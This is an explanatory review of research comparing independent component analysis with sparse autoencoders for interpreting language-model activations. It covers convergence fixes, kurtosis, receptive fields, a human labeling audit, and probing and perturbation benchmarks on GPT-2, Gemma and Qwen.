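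A more serious concern is that Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether their ICA runs converged. They used less data for ICA because it converged slowly. Liu and Han argue that unoptimized software led researchers to underestimate ICA, and they cite this baseline as an example.

The limit of $d$ components does not explain ICA's lower average score, because when Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders with fewer features than dimensions, the features scored about as well as those from large dictionaries. The limit does restrict how many features ICA can find. The researcher who described the data shortage doubted that more data would help ICA much, because it has no room for rare features, but thought that a better run might beat the published baseline.

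Average scores also don't measure how much of each activation a method captures. A full set of ICA components reconstructs the activations exactly, whereas replacing the layer-2 activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, from 25 to 40.

Autoencoder features may also benefit from a threshold. The learned bias is almost always negative, so a feature becomes active only when the activation points strongly enough in its direction. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this threshold explained the result by allowing only the $K$ most active ICA or PCA directions at each token, with $K$ equal to the average number of active features in an autoencoder. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the gap.

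Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss the arbitrary sign of ICA components, which may have put ICA at a disadvantage. An autoencoder feature's activation cannot be negative, but an ICA component can take either sign. GPT-4 saw only the fragments with the highest activations, so each explanation described one end of an axis. In word2vec embeddings, Musil and Mareček's annotator could usually name at most one end of a component. Cunningham and colleagues describe PCA directions as active on one side only. They do not say whether this also applies to ICA, though their threshold test treats the two methods alike.

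If activations behave the same way, GPT-4 would have been shown the wrong end of about half the meaningful components. Suppose the right ends score 0.3 on average and the wrong ends 0.1. The ICA average would be 0.2, and flipping every component so that its long tail is positive would raise it to 0.3. Scoring each component twice, once with each sign, would leave the average at 0.2. This problem could plausibly affect language models, since three of the four components that Liu and Han tested with specially written prompts had their pattern on the negative side.

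Two smaller rules had opposite effects on the scores. The procedure skipped any feature that varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, which kept nearly inactive autoencoder features out of the average. It also required each random fragment to contain some variation in the feature. For a sparse feature, such fragments resemble the top fragments and are harder to tell apart from them, which can lower the combined score.

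Cunningham and colleagues also left ICA out of their main test of whether directions affect the model's behavior. The model, Pythia-410M, had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other by supplying the recipient's name. They replaced its activations along selected directions with those from a version of the sentence with a different name, then measured how closely the output matched that version's output. Autoencoder features reached a given match with fewer replacements than principal components did, but an autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

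### From second place to weak baseline

The evidence in 2023 indicated only that, in most layers of one small model, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could describe autoencoder features better than they could describe components from scikit-learn's FastICA. The difference was small or absent in layers near the output.

The scoring method also had weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work by Bills and colleagues that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations of neurons had high error rates, and that the neurons had little of the causal role the explanations implied. A direction can also score well without reflecting anything the model learned, because automated scores do not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights, according to *Sparse Autoencoders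 Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

Researchers have since given the judging model an easier task than predicting an activation value for every token. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in the benchmark SAEBench, where a language model predicts which unseen sequences activate a feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

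Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for analysing activations, and ICA received much less attention. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that a sparse autoencoder can be understood as ICA with an added noise model, fitted by gradient descent. The noise is the part of an activation that the features don't explain.

The 2023 comparison still influences how researchers describe ICA. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that early studies found ICA no more interpretable than autoencoders, and they cite only this study. They suggest this may be partly because ICA assumes there are no more sources than dimensions, and partly because real features may not be independent. The first reason fits the 2023 scores poorly, because small autoencoders scored as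 well as large ones.

ICA performed close to autoencoders in Liu and Han's 2026 benchmark, and they reject the view that it is a weak classical baseline. Given these results, Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method that could be improved substantially.

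## Fitting ICA to the residual streams of language models

The 2023 comparison with sparse autoencoders left open whether its ICA runs had converged. Liu and Han started from that problem in *ICA Lens*, published in June 2026. They fitted ICA to three models that are small by 2026 standards: OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 768 dimensions), Google's Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base (roughly 2,000 dimensions). The text came from Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They fitted each layer separately, on one million activations.

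### Why plain FastICA fails on activations

Transformers produce extremely long activation vectors at a few token positions, often at the start of a text. If one activation in 1,000 is 50 times as long as the others, its squared length is 2,500 times as large, and these rare activations supply about 71 percent of the total squared length in the data matrix. In a matrix with a million rows, about 1,000 rows would then largely determine the covariance matrix and therefore the whitening.

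Rows that are still very long after whitening can also distort the rotation. In FastICA's update rule, the $\tanh$ function keeps each row's weight below 1, but the average still includes the row's whole vector, so a very long row pulls an axis strongly toward itself.

The stopping rule causes a separate problem. After each round, standard FastICA checks how far every axis has turned:

$$\delta_j = 1 - \big|\,w_j^{\text{new}} \cdot w_j^{\text{old}}\,\big| .$$

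The algorithm stops when the largest $\delta_j$ is below a threshold of $10^{-4}$, meaning that no axis has turned by more than 0.81 degrees. This criterion is harder to meet with more components. If each component independently had a 99.9 percent chance of having settled, the chance that all of them had settled would be 46 percent for 768 components and 10 percent for 2,304.

Liu and Han found that a few slow or oscillating components could make the rule reject a whole layer. Some of these components may lie where the activations are close to Gaussian. Musil and Mareček gave the same explanation for the word2vec components that changed between runs.

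### Three changes to the fit

Liu and Han first divide each activation by its length, so that every row of the data matrix has length 1. In the example above, the unusually long activations would then make up 0.1 percent of the total squared length instead of 71 percent. The table shows in how many of GPT-2's 12 layers all the components settled.

| Activations per layer | Raw activations | Scaled to length 1 |
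|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 |

The first row also shows that convergence is no evidence that the axes are real. Convergence means only that the algorithm has stopped changing them. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, ICA can easily find spikes in noise, yet more layers converged than with a million activations.

Scaling discards the length of each activation, so two activations that point the same way become identical. The model's attention and feedforward steps also discard much of this information, because they rescale each activation before using it. But length still affects how much a later layer's output can change the vector's direction. Adding an output of length 10 can turn a vector of length 100 by at most 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by up to 30 degrees.

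Scaling also interferes with the linear model behind ICA. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular contributions, each of length 1. After scaling, each has length 0.58. If one contribution grows to 3 and the other two stay at 1, scaling shrinks those two to 0.30. A strong component therefore lowers the others at the same token, which can make scores dependent even if the original contributions were independent. Liu and Han reply that people could still label the resulting components and use them to alter the model's activations. One of the open questions listed in ICA Lens' *Future projects* is how much of the geometry of activations becomes simpler once their lengths are removed.

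Liu and Han next relax the stopping rule. They accept a layer if at least 95 percent of its components have converged by the iteration limit, and they keep the rest but flag them as unstable. In GPT-2, this allows up to 38 unstable components per layer. With a million activations per layer, the relaxed rule raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 6 for raw activations and from 8 to 10 for scaled ones.

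A component counts as "stable" here if it barely turned in the last round of one run. Li and colleagues' test of the fastText axes instead checked whether a component came back in other runs. A stable component could still be far from its final position, since an axis that turned 0.8 degrees per round in the same direction would count as stable in every round but move 40 degrees in 50 rounds.

For layers that fail even the relaxed rule, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard FastICA reduces the number of components by dropping the principal components with the smallest variances before searching for a rotation. The analysis therefore misses anything the model represents only in those directions.

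This seems to have happened often in Gemma. The audit described below drew 32 random components from Gemma's layers 7 to 24, and the highest component number among them is 575. If these layers had kept all 2,304 components, it would be practically impossible to draw no number above 575. Most of these layers probably kept 576 components, numbered from 0 to 575, a quarter of the full number.

A later refit avoids the reduction and has 2,304 components in all 26 layers, according to the model card *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*. The card lists exactly 50 FastICA rounds for every layer, which suggests that the program ran for a fixed number of rounds rather than until the components converged. In the original study, the GPT-2 fits with scaling and the relaxed rule took about 230 rounds per layer on average. The full set of components therefore doesn't show that the convergence problem is solved.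 The refit also excludes the start-of-document marker from the fitting sample, which removes one likely source of very long activations.

Liu's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also lists fits for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B Base and for Qwen 3.5 2B. The 2B fit is named after UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. ICA can find at most one component per dimension, and fits on different text could help with this limit. Barez and colleagues note that exceeding it would require an extended, overcomplete form of ICA, while ICA Lens also suggests running ordinary ICA on several kinds of text and pooling the components.

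Memory limits how far the present program can scale, because the program holds all the activations of a layer at once. A million Gemma activations take up 9.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. According to ICA Lens, this will likely become a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

### Kurtosis of random, autoencoder and ICA directions

Liu and Han then measured how far activations depart from a Gaussian distribution along different kinds of directions. They took a million scaled activations per layer, computed the inner product of each with a given direction, and calculated the excess kurtosis of the results. They did this for 32,768 random directions, for the decoder directions of publicly available sparse autoencoders, and for the reading directions of the ICA components.

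The random directions had a kurtosis near zero in all three models. The autoencoder directions had higher values, and the ICA directions generally had the highest.

Noise is unlikely to explain the kurtosis of the ICA components. By the earlier estimate of $d^2/n$, one row of noise can add about 0.6 to a component's kurtosis in GPT-2 and about 4 in Qwen. In Liu and Han's random audit samples, 49 of 50 GPT-2 components and 44 of 50 Qwen components exceeded these values. However, the estimate wrongly treats tokens from the same document as independent.

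ICA's lead over autoencoders in kurtosis is much weaker evidence, because ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han present the result as a check that the fit worked. They also measured kurtosis on scaled activations from Pile-10k, the same kind of data they had fitted ICA on.

The comparison also pairs two different kinds of direction. A component's reading direction $b_j$ is perpendicular to the writing directions $a_k$ of all the other components when ICA returns the full number of components:

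$$a_k \cdot b_j = 0 \quad \text{for } k \neq j .$$

The inner product of an activation with $b_j$ therefore contains only component $j$. An autoencoder's decoder directions $v_k$ are writing directions, and they overlap. If $e$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the inner product with one of them is

$$x \cdot v_j = b\cdot v_j + \sum_k f_k(x)\,(v_k \cdot v_j) + e\cdot v_j ,$$

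which mixes in every active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $v_j$.

Such mixing can greatly lower a feature's measured kurtosis. Suppose a feature is either on or off and is active on one token in 1,000. By the formula for yes-or-no properties, its activation has an excess kurtosis of about 995. If the feature supplies a tenth of the variance along its decoder direction and independent Gaussian interference supplies the rest, the excess kurtosis along that direction is $0.1^2 \times 995 \approx 10$. The highest value among the 150 ICA components in the audit is 298, which is above 10 but below 995, so measuring the kurtosis of the features' actual activations could reverse the ranking.

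A fairer test would compare ICA scores with feature activations, or ICA writing directions with decoder directions. Still, the existing result shows that autoencoders, which are not trained to maximize kurtosis, find directions that are less Gaussian than random ones, so the two methods partly overlap in the kind of structure they find.

### How much context a component needs

A heavy tail does not show whether a component responds to a single word, a phrase or the subject of a whole document. To tell these apart, Liu and Han defined the effective receptive field (ERF), which measures how many tokens, counting back from and including the target token, are enough to restore a component's response.

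For each component, they find its strongest response in either direction. They then collect examples with the same sign and at least half that strength, usually about 20. For each example, they feed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The ERF of the example is

$$\min\{\,k \le 11 : \text{component } j \text{ is among the 15 strongest, with its original sign}\,\},$$

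or 11 if no length works. The component's ERF is the average over its examples. A value of 1 means that the token alone is enough.

A GPT-2 component for the word *after* has an ERF of 1, and one for mentions of a spokesperson has an ERF of 5.3. In Gemma, the ERF is 8.6 for a component that responds when the text refers back to one of two recently introduced alternatives, and 9.2 for a component for repeated identifiers with rising numbers.

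Most components in the early layers have a short ERF, but some already depend on context. Later layers have more components that need medium or long stretches of text, though many components there still respond to single tokens. The components with the longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers, so context dependence doesn't rise steadily with depth.

ERF and kurtosis have a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so components with heavier tails tend to need less context. Liu and Han use this correlation to explain the 2023 link between kurtosis and interpretability scores. If a component responds to something ten tokens earlier, a list of its top examples may show no pattern. They do not claim to have shown that the link is causal.

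Part of the correlation may come from the definition of ERF. Token embeddings don't depend on context, so all their components should have an ERF of 1, but one component of Gemma's token embeddings has an ERF of 1.7. Because context makes no difference, each example must count as either 1 or 11, so an average of 1.7 means that about 7 percent counted as 11. In those examples, the component probably wasn't among the 15 strongest even with the full text. The definition requires the component to be in the top 15 with the shortened text, but not with the full text.

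This flaw would mostly affect components whose strongest responses are modest, and these tend to have low kurtosis. They could be assigned a long ERF even if they need little context, which would produce a negative correlation between ERF and kurtosis. Requiring the response to recover, for example, half of its original strength would avoid the problem.

The cutoff of 15 is also easier to meet in layers with fewer components. With 768 components, one chosen at random has about a 1 percent chance of being in the top 15 with the right sign. In a layer refitted with 96 components, the chance would be about 8 percent. Shortening the text also moves the target token close to the beginning, where activations can be unusual. ICA Lens describes ERF as a useful heuristic and lists testing its robustness and comparing recovery rules as future work.

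### Whether people can label the components

To find out how many components have a recognizable pattern, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model and had annotators label the end of each component with the strongest response. The annotators looked at top examples in their original context, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component. They revised the label until it fit the examples and the test sentences.

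| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

In this way, 142 of the 150 components received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. Musil and Mareček's annotator, working only from word lists, could name 77 percent of the word2vec components.

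The audit also shows more directly that components with low kurtosis are less likely to receive a high-confidence label. Only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis below 1.5 received one, compared with 126 of the other 140. A few heavy-tailed components are also hard to explain. The clearest case is a Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 that responds to apostrophes in a pattern the annotators could not identify.

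To test the component labeled "Gaming language" in GPT-2's layer 10, for example, the annotators paired each written sentence about video games with one that had a similar structure but a different subject. The component's rank is its position among all components at the target token.

| Subject of the sentence | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| When to fight a dragon in a team game | 21.49 | 1 |
| When to leave before dinner | 0.16 | 634 |
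| A game character whose mistake overwhelms the healers | 16.43 | 1 |
| A manager whose mistake overwhelms the team | −0.33 | 471 |

In the sentence about healers, the target token is *by*, so the component responds to the subject of the passage even at a word unrelated to games.

A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels, again by writing sentences, and scored each from 0 to 10. The evidence supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6, and 112 labels scored at least 8. This expert had seen the labels before testing them, so the check was not blind. Someone who started from the examples alone might have proposed different labels.

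Many of the revised labels are also narrower than the originals. "Scientific research, Citation" became a label for the period after the title of a scientific reference, and "Polynomial, Quadratic expression" became a label for the minus sign in such expressions. The citation component scored −9.48 on a reference formatted as "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." but only −2.05 on an ordinary sentence that mentioned Smith and Lee (2021). It seems to respond more to the format of a reference list than to science. A label can therefore pass the audit even if it makes a component sound more conceptual than it is.

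Most of the patterns are local. Of the 143 components that received a type, 54 responded mainly to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to surface features such as a first letter. Another 20 followed sentence-level patterns, and 25 followed a document's subject, the token's position, much earlier text or more complex conditions. The residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so ICA could probably find some of the single-word components in an untrained transformer. The 45 components with a wider scope are better evidence of what training adds.

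Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts. They sampled only stable components, and they did not audit autoencoder features, principal components or random directions in the same way. The audit therefore shows that careful annotators can label most stable ICA components, but it cannot show that these are easier to label than other directions. Including random directions, without telling the annotators which were which, would show how often people find a convincing label for a direction that did not come from ICA.

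### Four uses of "bank"

To see how components combine at a single token, Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses *bank* four times. In it, a woman named Maya first stops at a bank to deposit a check and later sits on a grassy river bank. The last sentence mentions a bank "with counters, accounts, and vaults" and then a bank of earth beside the river.

The four occurrences have identical token embeddings in GPT-2. Their strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". The table shows the first three of the five strongest components for each occurrence in two later layers.

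| Occurrence | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with a deposit | Financial; place or building; early in the document | Department; investment; dollar sign |
| Grassy bank | Water; follows *on*; financial | Crouching or sitting; body movement; on something |
| Bank with vaults | Financial; follows *a*; place or building | Department; investment; area or field |
| Bank of earth | Place or building; follows *a*; financial | Product or organization; together or couple; area or field |

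In the grassy bank example, the word *bank* has components for water, posture and movement, which together describe the scene. Other components correspond to grammar or position, such as whether the word follows *a*. No single component separates the financial sense of *bank* from the river sense.

The last occurrence refers to a river bank, but a financial component is among its strongest in layer 8, and components for departments and investment rank fourth and fifth in layer 10. These components reflect the context available to GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. When it reaches the word, it has processed the counters, accounts and vaults but not the words "of earth".

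Liu and Han think that the words before the first *bank*, "Maya stopped at the", favor the financial meaning. The word itself may have more influence, since its embedding has a strong mortgage component, and a financial component is among the five strongest in layers 6 and 8 even for the grassy bank. GPT-2 may represent *bank* as financial by default and add components for the river scene when the context describes one. Putting the word after a neutral phrase would help separate the two explanations.

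Spelling information also persists through surprisingly many layers. In layer 18 of Gemma and Qwen, a "Letter B" component is still among the five strongest at some of the occurrences.

A list of five components does not show how much of the activation they represent. The newer release of the software reports this as an energy share, which *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* defines as a component's squared score divided by the sum of all squared scores at that token. If the five strongest components had a combined share of 20 percent, for instance, the list would leave out most of the activation.

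Liu and Han also followed single components through whole sentences. The financial component in GPT-2's layer 6 stayed near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. In the sentence about Maya's deposit, it became active around *bank* and stayed active near *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*, so it tracks a financial context, not just the word *bank*. Another component in the same layer was strongest near "to study" in the library sentence, but it also responded to stopping at the bank and waiting in line. Its label describes arriving somewhere for a purpose, a pattern that a reader who saw only its top token might have missed.

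### King and queen before any context

In word2vec, the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lies close to the vector for *queen*. This suggests that *king* and *queen* differ mainly in gender. Researchers can use ICA to check how else the two words differ.

In Qwen's token embeddings, *king* and *queen* share a component that Liu and Han label "Royal". *Queen* also has strong components for women and for the letter Q. The strongest components of *king* include ones for the letter K, word structure and common tokens, but not one for men. The two vectors thus differ in spelling as well as gender.

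Other pairs follow a similar pattern. *Actor* and *actress* share components for acting and film, and *actress* also has a strong component for women. *Father* and *mother* share a component for parents, but here each word has its own gender component, and *mother* also has one for birth and pregnancy. *Brother* and *sister* share components for friends, parents, and sons and daughters, but neither has a sibling component among its strongest.

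Liu and Han interpret the missing male component for *king* and *actor* as an asymmetry that a single difference vector would hide. This is consistent with the one-sided components that Musil and Mareček found in word2vec. But each list covers only the five strongest components, so *king* could have a male component in sixth place. That component's score would show how large the asymmetry is.

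## How ICA components compare with sparse autoencoder features and principal components

Liu and Han's human audit covered only ICA components. In the second half of their study, they compared ICA components, SAE features and principal components on tests from the benchmark suite SAEBench, then checked how often ICA and SAEs find the same directions.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. Sparse probing lets the probe use only $k$ features, so a method scores well if it packs a concept into a few of them. One of the tasks comes from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. For the topic "World", the test works as follows:

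1. Run the language model on each article and compute every feature's activation at every token of the chosen layer.
2. Average each feature over the article's tokens. This gives one value $z_{ij}$ for article $i$ and feature $j$.
3. Rank the features by the difference between World articles ($T_1$) and other articles ($T_0$),
$$\Big|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1} z_{ij}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0} z_{ij}\Big| ,$$
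and keep the top $k$.
4. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ features and measure its accuracy on new articles.

Because ICA scores can have either sign, Liu and Han split each score $s_j$ into two non-negative features,

$$f_j^+ = \max(s_j, 0), \qquad f_j^- = \max(-s_j, 0),$$

and did the same for PCA. The split can preserve information that averaging would destroy. If a component scores 4 on one token, $-4$ on another and 0 on the other six, its average over the article is zero, but each side averages 0.5.

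The comparison included public SAEs, such as those Google released with *Gemma Scope* (2024), and Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary from stored activations with little training. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han added Matryoshka SAEs. Training forces the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, which lets it serve as a smaller dictionary.

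The results cover eight datasets and two layers per model. Liu and Han plot accuracy against $k$ without listing the values, so only the ranking of the methods is clear. ICA's accuracy was close to that of the public SAEs in all three models and consistently higher than that of PCA and ITDA. On Gemma's layer 12, ICA also beat the reduced Matryoshka dictionaries, so a smaller dictionary alone does not explain its accuracy.

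The gap between ICA and PCA must come mainly from the direction of the axes, because $k$ components from FastICA span the same subspace as the first $k$ principal components, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Suppose World articles differ from the rest by two standard deviations on one ICA component and not at all on the others. If scores are normally distributed and the classes are the same size, a probe on that component classifies 84 percent of articles correctly. If a rotation spreads the difference evenly over 100 axes, a probe on one axis is right 54 percent of the time, a probe on 16 axes is right 66 percent of the time, and a probe needs all 100 axes to reach 84 percent again.

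Step 3 compares raw differences, which could also put PCA at a disadvantage. ICA components all have variance 1 over the tokens. If the PCA scores were not whitened, an axis with a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 1 would rank above one with a standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.9, even though the second axis separates the classes far better.

### What a probing score measures

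The evidence that ICA matches the SAEs is limited by how small a difference the benchmark can detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Average probing accuracy was 0.722 with one feature and 0.852 with five. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it exceeds 0.035 with one feature or 0.012 with five. These thresholds do not include the variation between ICA fits with different random starts.

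Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from known feature directions. Probing accuracy was higher for SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely. However, with 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore score about the same on this test even if one has recovered the features much better.

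A partly random SAE can also score well on sparse probing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions were fixed at their random starting values, or whose decoder directions stayed close to those values. These baselines scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Ranking 73,728 features probably turns up a few useful ones even if their directions are largely random. ICA has far fewer features, so its result is more impressive, but a random rotation of the whitened activations would be a useful control.

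Matching an SAE is also a modest achievement if SAEs are poor at probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, including logistic regression on the activations themselves. When they added SAE probes as an option, they picked them for 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or mislabeled examples, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

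Kantamneni and colleagues did not test ICA. If every ICA component is kept and none is split by sign, the scores are an invertible linear transformation of the scaled activation, so a linear probe can represent the same classifiers on either. A probe on ICA scores could do better than one on the scaled activation only if choosing a few components, or splitting them by sign, helped the probe generalize.

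Some researchers think that probing is the wrong test for these methods. On the forum LessWrong, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline, whereas probing requires a concept chosen in advance. The same could be true of ICA. A direct test would be to form hypotheses from each method's list of features and count how many hold up on new data.

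### Removing the features tied to a class

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a few features can be used to change one concept without disturbing others. It first trains a separate probe for every class, for example one for each AG News topic. For a target class such as World, it finds the $N$ features most closely tied to that class, sets them to zero, rebuilds the activations and runs all the probes again. Let $D_{i\to j}$ be the drop in the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after removing the features tied to class $i$. The score is

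$$\text{TPP} = \text{average of } D_{i\to i} \;-\; \text{average of } D_{i\to j} \text{ over } j \neq i .$$

If removing the World features lowers the World probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the score for that class is 0.25.

For ICA, Liu and Han recombined the two sides of each component after the removal as $s_j = f_j^+ - f_j^-$ and rebuilt the activation with the writing directions. ICA scored higher than the public SAEs at small and medium $N$ in all three models. Its effect on the target probe rose quickly over the first few removals, while the other probes changed little. At large $N$, the SAEs caught up and sometimes scored higher.

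The size of the basis could produce both results. Suppose a class depends on six broad ICA components, or on 60 narrow SAE features that contribute equally. Removing the six ICA components erases the class completely, while removing six of the SAE features erases only a tenth of it. Removing 60 from either basis erases the class completely, but 54 of the ICA components removed are unrelated to the class, and losing them may damage other probes.

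At $N = 500$, this problem becomes severe. GPT-2's 768 components have 1,536 sides, so the test removes about a third of them. For Gemma, a full basis has 4,608 sides, and the test removes 11 percent of them. That rises to 43 percent if the layer kept only 576 components, as most of the middle and later layers probably did. In a 16,384-feature SAE dictionary, 500 features are only 3 percent of the total. Most SAE features are also already zero at any given token, so setting them to zero changes nothing there, whereas an ICA component has a nonzero score at almost every token.

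Chanin's measurements are consistent with SAEs spreading a class over many features. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, the TPP score rose from 0.094 at $N = 50$ to 0.345 at $N = 500$.

### Problems with the perturbation test

Chanin advises researchers not to use TPP at all. At $N = 50$, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, and that is almost as large as the average score. More training also lowered the TPP score at $N = 50$ and above for every SAE in the audit, which would wrongly suggest that training makes SAEs worse.

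Chanin could check the benchmarks against the true feature directions in the synthetic activations. The table gives the rank correlation, across SAEs, between each benchmark score and how closely the learned directions match the true ones. The last row is a control that uses rare features the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, so its correlations should be near zero.

| Benchmark | Fewest features | Medium | Most features |
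|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In Chanin's audit, TPP at $N = 10$, the standard setting, was unrelated to SAE quality, and at every setting the control correlated with quality more strongly than the real test did. ICA therefore leads at small $N$, where the score is least informative. The lead appears in all three models, so random variation is unlikely to explain it, but it could still reflect something other than what TPP is meant to measure. Chanin tested only SAEs, so the audit does not show whether TPP's flaws favor ICA.

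Liu and Han cite the audit and treat TPP as one diagnostic among several. The sparse probing result supports their case more strongly. TPP shows that removing a few ICA components can affect one probe much more than others, but a probe is a classifier that researchers add to the model. ICA Lens lists changing the model's own behavior in this way as future work, to be compared with strong task-specific methods.

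### Do the two methods find the same directions?

Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE decoder direction in the same layer that had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the component's writing direction. Most components had a moderately similar SAE direction, and the typical similarity changed little with depth.

The table shows the components with the lowest, median and highest similarity among the 50 audited components of each model. The last column gives the rank of the matching SAE feature among all SAE features at the token where the ICA component is strongest.

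| Model | ICA component | Cosine | Rank of the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | *water*, *removed* | 0.10 | inactive |
| | *after* | 0.44 | 1 |
| | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma | "71" in a contract number | 0.09 | inactive |
| | Accusation of bad behavior | 0.43 | 33 |
| | Female-centered narrative | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen | Certain name | 0.08 | inactive |
| | Study protocol | 0.42 | 1 |
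| | *either/or*, *whether/or* | 0.68 | 3 |

The matching feature is active in all six cases where the cosine similarity is above 0.4. This is better evidence of a shared pattern than the cosine alone, although each case covers only one token. The feature for *after* ranks first with a cosine of 0.44, while the one for conditional repetition ranks 14th with 0.75, so a closer match in direction isn't always a closer match in behavior. Correlating the component's and the feature's activations over many tokens would measure their agreement better.

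Picking the best of tens of thousands of directions produces some similarity by chance. Since the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, the largest of $M$ absolute values has a median of about $t/\sqrt d$, where $t$ satisfies

$$P(|Z| > t) = \frac{\ln 2}{M}$$

for a standard normal variable $Z$. With 16,384 SAE features, $t$ is about 4.1, so chance gives about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and about 30,000 features, it gives 0.15. The median similarities of 0.43 and 0.44 are well above these values.

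But this calculation assumes that the SAE directions are spread evenly. If they were, a dictionary of 30,000 directions would almost never leave a GPT-2 component with a best match as low as 0.10. The directions must therefore be concentrated in some parts of the space, with few in others.

ICA writing directions are also likely to cluster, because undoing the whitening stretches them along the directions in which activations vary most. If the ICA and SAE directions lay in the same 100 dimensions, chance would produce a best match of about 0.40 with 16,384 features, close to the observed medians. A better baseline would rotate the whitened activations at random and match the resulting writing directions to the SAE in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues similarly draw some of their random SAE directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

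Liu and Han interpret the weakly matched components as structure that no single SAE feature captures. The three weakest matches give this interpretation mixed support. The Gemma and Qwen components received only low-confidence labels and have an excess kurtosis of 1.0 or less, so they may be mostly noise. The GPT-2 component for *water* is more convincing because it has a high-confidence label. But the SAE might represent *water* with several features, none of which points in quite the same direction as the ICA component.

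The search also runs in only one direction. Gemma's layers have at most 2,304 ICA components, so if each could match only one of the 16,384 SAE features, at least about 86 percent of the features would have no match.

Close matches between ICA components and SAE features can help researchers check the SAE features' labels. The website Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature as positive affirmations and encouragement, but its closest ICA component has the label "Female-centered narrative". Liu and Han tested the feature with three sentences. Its activation was 99.5 for a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 for a man with the same interests, and 40.75 for a man passionate about cars, football and video games. The published label seems too narrow, but changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the pronoun did, so the feature may respond to the topics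 as much as to gender.

### Spans of text and single tokens

ICA components and SAE features also differ in how their activations vary along a sentence. Liu and Han compared them in GPT-2 on the sentence about Maya's visit to the bank. They picked the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature for each token, then plotted the activations of all the selected directions across the sentence. Most SAE features peaked at one token or a short span. Several ICA components varied more smoothly and stayed active across the sentence's financial words.

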